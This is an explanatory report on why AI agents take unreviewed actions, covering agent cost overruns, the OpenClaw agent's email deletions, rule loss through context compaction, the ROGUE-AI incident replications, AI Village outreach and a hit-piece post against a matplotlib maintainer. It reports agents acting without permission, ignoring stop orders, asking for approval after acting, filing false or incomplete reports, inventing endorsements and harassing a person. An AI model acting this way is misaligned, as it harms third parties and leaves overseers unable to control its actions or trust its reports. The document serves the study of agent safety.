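Billing delay can explain why a large bill goes unnoticed for hours or a day, but a project at Amazon ran over budget for five months before anyone noticed. Jacobs describes it in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, drawing on internal discussions seen by the Financial Times. The project used a Claude model to match information about authors with product listings, and it failed. It cost $1.8 million, 860% over an original budget of about $190,000.

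Another Amazon project, meant to speed up deliveries, cost an extra $134,000, and staff took more than two weeks to notice. If both overruns built up evenly, the extra cost was about $440 an hour for the author project and at most $400 an hour for the delivery project. The author project's overrun was twelve times as large almost entirely because it went unnoticed for longer.

Somebody could have compared the spending with the budget at any point in those five months. One senior employee said it was hard to work out what anything involving AI cost, and engineers said the same mistakes in ordinary software had been "trivially cheap". A team used to cheap mistakes has little reason to check its bill every week. Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples, and they are small for a company with more than $180 billion in quarterly revenue. That may partly explain the late discovery,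 since $440 an hour is easy to miss in accounts of that size.

The largest figure in circulation is also the least certain, because it rests on one consultant's remark about an unnamed client and can't be checked. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), the consultant said the client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. Lichtenberg later attributed a $500 million month to Amazon, but nothing in the Axios report supports that.

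If the bill of half a billion dollars in a month is real, it came from unlimited use by a whole workforce, not one runaway agent. It works out to nearly $17 million a day, or about $167 per employee if the company had 100,000 of them. A person running coding agents all day could spend that much without anything going wrong, so an alert designed to detect one faulty run might find nothing. Presumably only some of the work was worth its price; a technology chief at another firm told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather. Only someone watching the company's total spending would have seen the problem, and a daily total would have shown it in the first week.

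## Why agents act before anyone has reviewed the action

When an agent's bill grows slowly, someone can still step in even if the alert comes late. But someone has to review an email before the agent sends it, because there is no time to step in afterwards. There are several quite different reasons why nobody does.

### No approval step

The simplest reason is that nobody set up an approval step. If the invoice firm lets the agent send email without approval so that it can work overnight, the reminders go out before anyone at the firm has read them, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

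An instruction such as "ask me before you send anything" is only part of the context the model uses to pick an action. The model will usually ask first, but if it sends a message without asking, the mail system will still accept it. Such an instruction is easy to mistake for an approval step, which holds an action back whatever the model writes.

### A rule that existed only as text

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she used the agent on her real one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported agent failures, puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

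Willison describes screenshots Yue posted, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed every process on it. Her post about the incident had close to 10 million views by early March (Fortune, 2026).

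Yue says that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out the instruction to wait. No one else has confirmed this explanation. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not verify what happened to the inbox, and suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

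The explanation is also incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told a commenter she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent carried on after three orders to stop, all of which came after the compaction. The agent later apologised and said it had saved a hard rule to its memory, again only as text: show the plan, get explicit approval, then act.

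Experiments support the mechanism, though not its role in Yue's case. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, but did not permit it to delete anything.

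In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. Losing the instruction clearly mattered, but it probably wasn't the only cause, because "continue" can look like approval. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

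Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test with rules an office agent might have. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in the context. After the context was compacted once, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 59%.

Violations rose most for rules specific to one company. They rose by 62 percentage points for a ban on emailing people outside the company and by 43 points for a $100 limit on purchases, but didn't rise for a rule against disclosing a customer's social security number. Models are already trained to be careful with social security numbers, even without a reminder, but they can't apply a $100 limit unless it's in the text they're given.

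Chen made the summaries short on purpose, which raises these figures. The violation rate was 7% with summaries of up to 300 words and 28% with 15 words. Where the rule is stored also matters. In a smaller test with three models, violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software keeps whole through compaction, but they rose by 45 percentage points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. The hard rule that Yue's agent saved might therefore do no better than her original instruction, unless the software reloads it after every compaction.

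### Rebuilding incidents to test the blamed cause

Incident reports usually describe the damage but seldom prove what caused it. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore built ROGUE-AI, a system that treats each report as a claim about the cause and tests it by experiment. AI agents do most of the work, searching for reports, comparing each with the most detailed source available, and rebuilding the incident offline with fake data and accounts. A model from a different company reviews each reconstruction.

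The system made 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Each contains the task that the agent had and the hazard that the report blames. All but two also have at least one control, normally the same set-up without the hazard. In a replication of a coding agent's deletion of a live company database, for instance, the project's tests use the live database, while in the control they use a temporary one. After each session a fixed program, not a model, inspects the files, accounts and sent mail to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard is then

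effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

Each of five models ran three times in every condition. With the hazard present, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 18% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. In the controls, the rate was at most 1%. The models still caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions in the 48 replications that had no attacker, so the result doesn't depend on attackers.

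In 19 of the replications, the agent could take a serious action without the confirmation, limit or narrower permissions that a human procedure would require. The models caused harm in 29% to 44% of those sessions, a higher rate than in the replications overall, and in at most 3% of the controls.

Newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Among those five, however, the set-up mattered far more than the choice of model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models accounted for 2%. Switching from one of these models to another therefore makes little difference if the agent can still reach the live database.

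### The task asked for it, or the hazard stayed out of sight

The invoice agent's reminder to the joinery was a mistake, but it's hard to say what the agent did wrong. Its task called for a reminder, and the ledger didn't show that the joinery had already paid.

Most of the harm explained in ROGUE-AI happened in one or both of these ways. ROGUE-AI took 208 sessions that had ended in harm and cut each one just before the first harmful step. The same model then chose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times with each of several edits, tested separately. One edit removed the task's request for the step, another added a warning, and another repeated the rule in the user's message. An edit was counted as identifying a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

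| What the edits showed | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step, or put pressure on the agent | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 |
| The agent needed the user to repeat the rule | 32 |
| The agent followed text from a third party, with no attacker | 21 |
| A warning helped only if it came early | 19 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| A warning helped only right before the step | 6 |
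| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| A rare slip that the model seldom repeated | 14 |

A session can count in several of the first seven rows. At least one of these rows applied to 118 sessions, and in 94 of those the cause was the task, the unseen hazard or both. The agent followed an attacker's text in only 13 sessions, so a filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing in most of the others.

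The 42 sessions where the agent saw the hazard and went ahead are harder to deal with, because no edit helped, not even a warning directly before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of them. These 42 sessions, the 14 slips and the 34 sessions that fit no row of the table make up over two fifths of the harm, so the causes in the table are far from a full account.

Agents can also fail to recognise a hazard they have been shown. A model that judged 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 64 in which the agent had already read a tool result that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard.

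### Warnings that name the consequence

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm over whole sessions. For each model, they picked 7 to 11 replications that it had failed at least twice in three runs, changed one element, and reran the task from the start. The table shows the range across models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
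| A safe way to finish the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 1 session in 40, up to 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the best result, with harm in 1 of 40 sessions when a note gave both the hazard and the consequence, compared with 58% when the note gave only the hazard. Writing "these tests will drop the live database" evidently works better than writing just "these tests use the live database", because the model doesn't reliably infer the consequence.

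Repeating the rule had surprisingly little effect, though people tend to try it first after an incident. A rule against changing live data doesn't help if the agent doesn't realise that the tests will change it.

Developers can write such a warning only if they already know about the hazard. A developer who knows that the tests wipe the live database can have them use a different database, which is safer than a warning. Warnings are more useful where the danger is general and permanent. For example, a mail tool could show the agent a reminder before every message that it will arrive immediately and can't be recalled, though these experiments didn't test such a broad warning.

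### What a simulation can show

A replication can establish that the blamed cause is enough to produce the reported harm with a current model, but not that it did so at the company in question. The researchers had no access to the companies' logs, and reports seldom name the model or include the conversation before the harmful step. The replications use neutral defaults for these missing details.

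Wang, Alam and colleagues say that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, a figure that includes further rounds after the main runs. In the main runs, the five models caused harm at least once in 57 replications, or 53%. In the further rounds, older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the other 51 without any change to the replication. Another 16 reproduced it after builders gave the agent more turns, restored a missing detail of the product or removed something that wasn't in the report. The 89% figure is good evidence that the reports describe possible failures, but weaker evidence that today's models would repeat them.

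The rates for individual incidents are less reliable than the overall rates. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets produced harm about equally often, in 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but for 5 of the 11 incidents, one set reproduced the incident and the other did not. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 attempts at a rebuilt version of Yue's inbox, but this is weak evidence for the same reason. The result might have been different with another rebuild or with the model Yue used.

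Results from a simple test program may not carry over to real products. The researchers ran ten of the replications, all about destructive actions, in Codex and Claude Code with approval prompts switched off. In every run of one replication, the agents in both products copied empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in the other nine. The same models behaved almost the same way in the test program, which is reassuring, but only for this type of incident.

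These percentages come from replications that each start from a reported incident and put the hazard directly in the agent's path. An ordinary working day contains far fewer such hazards, and nobody has counted them, so a business can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own agents will do damage.

### Agents that run into an error

An agent can also stray from its task because of a small error. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a researcher's website, and then simulated one of seven everyday errors, such as a missing file or a website refusing further requests. No attacker was involved. The team also ran the same jobs without errors for comparison.

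Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe behaviour that the graders rated medium or high in severity, with an average of two per affected run. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same grading found just one behaviour of that severity, so the method doesn't simply penalise normal work.

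Some of the agent's actions reached outside its workspace, or would have if the mail tool had been real. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to download a data file from a website. It tried other addresses, archives and a third-party service, through which it found the site owner's résumé and email address. It then wrote to the owner to ask for the file, though nobody had asked it to contact anyone. In 912 error runs with GPT-5 across four agent systems, the graders counted 192 cases of unrequested contact with third parties, including some that the agent only planned or attempted.

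During a trial run, after failing to find a text file, an agent collected and read every text file in a researcher's public code. One was a well-known set of safety-test questions that included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter reached the university's administration and campus security.

The 64.9% includes searching folders unrelated to the task and making unsupported claims, which are undesirable but don't send anything to anyone. The researchers also made the obvious route fail, so the figure measures what agents do when blocked, not how often they are blocked. The finding still matters to anyone who leaves an agent running overnight, because files often go missing and websites often reject requests. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the problem, and some of the behaviours were more common in more capable models.

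Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than those without. Stopping an agent after a set number of steps would prevent some unsafe behaviour and save tokens. But a preliminary analysis by Jha and colleagues found that this limit also stops a lot of useful work.

### Permission requested after the action

Some agents ask for permission too late. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes a run in a simulated company whose finance department wanted to cut the monthly cloud bill from $8,240 to below $5,000. Switching off one group of development servers, which cost $3,400 a month, would be enough. When the agent looked up the servers, it read that another team had reserved them until Friday for a customer demonstration and that stopping them was not allowed.

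The company's policy required permission for this kind of step, and the agent had a tool for requesting it. The agent noted the requirement in its written reasoning but switched the servers off anyway, then sent the same command again. It asked for permission only after that, in words that suggested the servers were still running. The servers' owner refused. In its final report, the agent wrote that permission had been denied and that the bill therefore couldn't come down far enough, without mentioning that the servers were already off.

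In this case there was an approval process, but it was a tool the agent could ignore, and the command to stop the servers worked without it. The owner thought he was deciding whether to stop the servers, but the agent had already stopped them. Approving the request would not have helped. In another run, an agent stopped two groups of servers, one of which served customers, then got permission for both afterwards and reported the shutdowns as authorised.

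The researchers examined 1,081 simulated cases in which an agent had read that it lacked authorisation and acted anyway. When the agent asked for permission afterwards, its final report was false 70% of the time, against 8% otherwise. That comparison exaggerates the link, because one model, Muse, asked late far more often than the others and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it asked late. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request. The agents ran on four open models with imitation tools, and between 2% and 13% of runs involved a violation, depending on the model.

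False or incomplete reports also appeared in ROGUE-AI. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A manager who reads only the agent's final message would miss many of the actions that most needed review.

Researchers have begun to make the order of events part of their rules for grading agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts an action as authorised only if the user allowed it beforehand or at that moment. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) is more lenient and also accepts an agent that explains itself afterwards, as long as the user can still undo the action. For example, an agent may cancel a restaurant booking and then mention that another booking also matched the request, if the restaurant will restore the cancelled one. The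 invoice agent's reminder can't be undone once the joinery has received it. Under either rule, the agent could have asked someone in accounts first, and under the more lenient one it could also have settled the question itself by checking the bank record.

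## Outreach: emails and messages sent to people outside the company

Once the reminder reaches the joinery's mail server, the firm can't delete it and can only send a second email to apologise. Gmail's "undo" button works only because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending. Killing every process on the computer, as Summer Yue did to save her inbox, would only stop further emails.

An agent's attempts to correct its mistakes can add to the nuisance. In May 2026 Willison drew attention to an agent that ordered from suppliers. When it made a mistake, it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order.

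Outreach agents mostly write to strangers, such as possible buyers or journalists, rather than to existing customers like the joinery. Suppose the invoice firm has an agent look for new customers. The agent searches the web for names and addresses, and may guess an address if it can't find one. It then writes to each contact, and may invent reasons to buy. If the mail system accepts an email but confirms it too late, the agent's software sends it again and the contact gets two copies. When the agent reads the replies, it can mistake a polite refusal for interest. It then follows up with everyone who hasn't bought anything, which may include people who asked it to stop if compaction has removed their request from its context.

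Agents can send these messages faster than anyone can read them. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* begins with the author receiving six emails from one agent within a minute.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives each agent a computer, an email account and a goal, and publishes what they do. Some of its agents have done much the same work as a sales team, though the project isn't a business. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that over two weeks in 2025, four agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

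One false claim became more exaggerated as the agents repeated it. They had built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined in two separate emails. The agent on Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Soon it was writing in emails that Heifer found the tool valuable, and the agent on Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. The agent on Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but its notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation. After dozens of emails, it was telling people that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

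No such misunderstanding explained the false claims the agents made when they promoted a word puzzle. Most of them wrote accurately at first, but after five to ten emails they began inventing testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game in class. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Next to the invented user numbers, one agent had noted only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

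Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful, though it might have made false claims if it had written more. GPT-5 also wrote seven and invented endorsements. These are all 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### The email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him. Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the run from the project's logs.

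The agent took Pike's email address from the record of a code change on GitHub, using a trick that displays the author's full address. It noted the address at 18:37 and reported success at 18:43. In between, its session ended three times before it had finished the email, and each time it started another to continue.

After sending the email, the agent confirmed that it had clicked "send", that Gmail had displayed a notice, that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, and that the new one was at the top of the list. It then began choosing its next recipient. None of the entries Willison published addresses whether Pike would want the email.

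The same agent had already written to two other designers of programming languages that morning. *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, published by It's FOSS, quotes AI Village's own summary, which refers to hundreds of unsolicited emails and complaints from two more programmers. Some people blamed Anthropic because the email carried the name of its model, though Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment.

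Willison thinks the real fault was letting the agents write to strangers without human review, not the factual errors they made. He is right about Pike, since no one has reported an error in the email Pike received. But a business has to worry about both errors and unreviewed messages, because a false claim about a product can harm even someone who was glad to get the email.

### What AI Village changed

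The organisers first added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said they should probably have done so earlier, when the agents began writing to charities. Willison initially thought they should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead. But the agents have unrestricted use of a computer and could register for free webmail, so they would need the instruction anyway.

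Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes a later, stricter arrangement. Before contacting a real person, an agent must use a special tool to submit the recipient and the text to the organisers, who approve or refuse the request. They approve only outreach that offers substantial value to the recipient, because the agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first.

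The approval requirement is much better than the original instruction, because a person now reads the email if the agent asks for approval. But the agents still learn of the requirement from their instructions, and a refusal from the organisers is another instruction not to send. An agent can still send an email without using the approval tool, just as an agent switched off development servers before requesting permission.

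Binksmith says the agents also often don't read incoming mail or act on it. For a company, that mail would include complaints and requests to stop.

### Instinct and the mailbox owner's name

An assistant connected to someone's mailbox writes in that person's name. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology then in private testing, had sent an email from her account without checking with her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) describes the email as innocuous, but Stanton disconnected the assistant from her email account because she no longer trusted it. Spear Street Technology later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

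Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, yet three hours later it summarised her emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) explains that the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies for searching.

The last email in Vo's stored copies dated from before she disconnected, which fits the simpler explanation that Instinct had kept mail it copied earlier. Some accounts make this sound worse, including the machine-written summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, which states that Instinct went on accessing inboxes after users had revoked access. Revoking a credential stops an agent from fetching new mail or sending from the account. To remove what the agent has already copied, the owner has to get the company that runs it to delete the data.

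### Emails that people answer

Agents can write outreach that people take seriously. The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Fast Company that an agent had written to him about one of his recent papers "in quite a sophisticated way". After he posted about it, more agents saw the post and emailed him their own questions. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was less impressed, and in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* he calls two such emails "vaguely coherent". One sender wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, a goal that gives an agent good reason to contact as many people as it can.

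Machine-written email can also get results on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site that published nearly 100 articles with real quotes gathered through emails from invented reporters. This was deliberate, and it worked partly because people thought they were answering a journalist. A company that used its agents this way might get more replies at first, but it would be deceiving potential customers.

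### How complaints block later mail

An unwanted email takes up a minute or so of its recipient's time. The harm to the sender comes later, through the mail providers, which decide whether to put a message in the inbox, put it in the spam folder or refuse it. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, when recipients often mark a company's mail as spam, Gmail becomes more likely to treat the company's future messages as spam. The reports also lower the reputation of its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The invoice firm probably sends its sales emails, invoices and reminders from one domain, so complaints about the sales emails can send the invoices and reminders to the spam folder.

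| Provider | Complaint rate | Requests to unsubscribe | Extra rules for large senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, personal accounts | Below 0.1%, never 0.3% or more | Act within 48 hours | From about 5,000 emails a day |
| Yahoo | Below 0.3% of mail delivered to the inbox | Act within 2 days | Some requirements apply only to bulk senders |
| Outlook.com | No percentage | Must be easy to find and use | Above 5,000 emails a day |

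The Gmail figures come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the Yahoo figures from Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*, and the last row from Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. The extra rules require, among other things, technical proof that a message comes from the domain it names.

Gmail delivery for large senders suffers when their spam rate is above 0.1% and gets worse from 0.3%. Above 0.3%, a large sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Even then, Gmail may take some time to adjust how it sorts the company's mail, according to Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues*.

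Agents can easily break these rules by accident. Google advises raising volume slowly and warns that suddenly doubling it can damage a domain's reputation. A firm that normally sends 50 emails a day and lets an agent send 2,000 has increased its volume fortyfold. Microsoft forbids senders to try the same recipient again after a permanent refusal, but an agent might do so if it treats the refusal as a temporary error. Google permanently classes a company as a bulk sender once it has sent close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. An agent sending six emails a minute to such accounts would reach 5,000 in about 14 hours.

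Google's rules don't cover mail to business accounts on Google Workspace, so these thresholds matter less to a firm that sells only to other companies. A small sender may get no warning of complaints, because Google's dashboard can leave out complaint data when volume is low. Yahoo sends senders a copy of each complaint if they sign their mail and enrol in its feedback programme. It also recommends sending marketing from different servers than invoices and alerts, so that complaints about the marketing do less harm to delivery of the other mail.

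### Legal duties for commercial email

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act covers any email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, including email to other businesses. According to the FTC, the consumer-protection agency that enforces it, the sender must:

- give accurate sender details and an honest subject line
- make clear that the message is an advertisement, and include a postal address
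- explain how to opt out, and keep the opt-out working for at least 30 days
- stop within 10 business days of a request

The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each email. The White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled the usual yearly increase. Hiring another company to send the emails doesn't transfer the responsibility, so using a vendor's agent probably doesn't either. Laws against deceptive advertising may also apply, for example if a sales email included an invented endorsement like Heifer's.

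The joinery's reminder is exempt from most of this. One of the FTC's examples is an account statement for $1,000 due by the end of June that mentions a new product line in its last sentence. The FTC treats it as a message about an existing transaction, which mainly has to be truthful about who sent it. If the agent opened the reminder with a summer discount and put the account details at the end, it would probably become an advertisement, subject to all the duties above.

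Mail providers want companies to act on opt-outs much sooner than US law requires. Either deadline is easy to meet if the mail system keeps a list of people who have opted out and blocks messages to them. Recording an opt-out only in an agent's context is much less safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce advises small businesses that Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have similar rules that differ in detail. An agent that finds its own contacts therefore also needs to know which country they live in.

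### Two thousand messages with a 3% error rate

Suppose the invoice firm's agent prepares 2,000 sales emails, and 3% of them, or 60, have a wrong recipient or an invented fact, or repeat an earlier email. If one in ten of the people who get these faulty emails complains, and nobody else does, there are six complaints. That is 0.3% of the 2,000 emails, a rate that senders should never reach under Gmail's guidelines. Assuming that nobody else complains is generous, because some people will report even a flawless sales email.

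At six emails a minute, the agent finishes in about five and a half hours. If it starts at ten in the evening, it will have sent all 60 faulty emails by the time anyone at the firm reads a complaint.

A limit of 50 emails a day spreads the 2,000-email campaign over 40 days. This gives people time to object, though it doesn't correct any of the emails. If 3% of the emails are faulty and one in ten of those leads to a complaint, the first complaint comes after 333 emails on average, or about a week. If the recipient complains directly to the firm and the firm stops the agent that day, about 10 faulty emails will have gone out instead of 60.

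If 3% of the emails are faulty, a reviewer who reads the first 50 before they are sent has a 78% chance of seeing at least one fault, because the chance that all 50 are fine is 0.97 to the power of 50, or 22%. If all the faults come from one mistake, such as a wrong column in the contact list, the firm can correct it and the other 1,950 emails will be fine. But if the agent invents a different fact each time, the reviewer removes one or two faulty emails and the other faulty emails still go out.

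The table gives the average number of faulty emails that reach somebody, assuming the reader misses nothing and the faults are spread evenly.

| Safeguard | One shared cause | A separate cause each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| First 50 read, no daily limit | 13 | 58.5 |
| 50 a day, stopped at the first complaint | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 10 |

After the complaint, the firm in the right-hand column has to give up the campaign or read every remaining email, because it can't simply fix the problem and restart.

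Faults may also be spread unevenly. The AI Village agents that promoted the puzzle mostly wrote accurate emails at first, so a reviewer who read only the first five might have approved the campaign. Reading the first fifty would probably have been enough to catch these agents' errors, but not those of an agent that starts inventing things after its context is compacted on the tenth day. Reviewing a few random emails every day would give the firm a better chance of noticing such errors.

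The daily limit also makes it practical to read every email. At a minute each, 2,000 emails take 33 hours to read, but 50 a day take only 50 minutes.

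## Content: posts, articles, code and customer answers published unchecked

A firm can correct or take down a faulty web page that its agent has published, but it can't tell who has already relied on the page or delete other people's copies. If the agent had sent 60 faulty emails instead, the firm could at least look up who received them.

### From brief to live page

Suppose the invoice firm also has an agent write its blog, with the brief "one article a week on getting paid on time". The agent searches the web, writes a draft and reads it over. It then sends the text to the firm's website in a tool call that sets the status to either "draft" or "publish", and the same login often allows both. Only staff can see a draft. If the agent chooses "publish", the page goes live within seconds, and the website may email it to subscribers before anyone at the firm knows it exists.

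In a newsroom or a marketing department, a text normally passes through several people before it gets that far.

| Check | Who usually makes it | What remains if the agent holds the login |
|---|---|---|
| Should this article exist? | The editor who commissions it | One brief, written for every article |
| Are the facts and quotes right? | An editor or fact-checker | The agent's own search, if it makes one |
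| Is it fair to the people it names? | An editor, sometimes a lawyer | The model's general caution |
| May outsiders see this material? | Whoever owns the material | Nothing, unless the agent asks |
| Is this the right place and time? | Whoever presses "publish" | A setting in a tool call |

All five can disappear together, because most of them happen only when a writer needs someone else to put the text online. The firm can tell the agent to check its facts, which probably helps, but the model is then checking its own work.

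### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

The agent then searched the web for personal information about him and published a roughly 1,100-word post on its own blog. The post accused him of prejudice and suggested that he felt threatened by software that could do his work. The agent also linked to the post in a comment on the rejected code.

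Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The volunteers decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a person either.

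The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to blog frequently because reading the blog was easier than getting messages. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After people reacted angrily, the operator told the agent only "you should act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the post.

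The operator also supervised the agent through the blog, so anything the agent reported there was public before the operator had read it. A company that follows its agents' work through a public changelog or social media account has the same problem.

The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private matters, and listed everything else as "fair game". The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator claims not to know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

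Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own. The code, the attack and the apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other faster than a person could have researched them. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub. If the operator did direct the attack, it was deliberate harassment, not the result of a missing review.

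### The answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

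The Information broke the story after seeing an internal incident report. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. The company also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that the post was labeled as written by a bot, that the employee knew this, and that further checks would have prevented the trouble. All of that may be true, but people on an engineering forum read answers in order to act on them. Readers also couldn't tell from the label that the engineer who requested the answer had never had a chance to test it.

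It's unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. If so, an approval step might only have delayed the bad advice, unless the engineer had spotted the mistake.

### Screenshots in public repositories

In the largest case, the security firm Glow counted more than 13,000 internal images that had ended up in public on GitHub, in over 900 repositories (stores of project files). They came from developers at more than 300 organisations. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, traces them to a routine request. A developer asks an agent to change something on a screen and attach before-and-after pictures, so that colleagues reviewing the change can see that it works.

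GitHub let people attach pictures to a proposed change only through a web browser, so coding agents, which work from the command line, couldn't attach them. Pictures stored in a private repository didn't display for reviewers, so the agents put them in a public one. In 93% of cases, the public repository was in an employee's personal account, where a company's security team wouldn't normally look. Programs that scan for leaked data often miss such images too, because they read only text.

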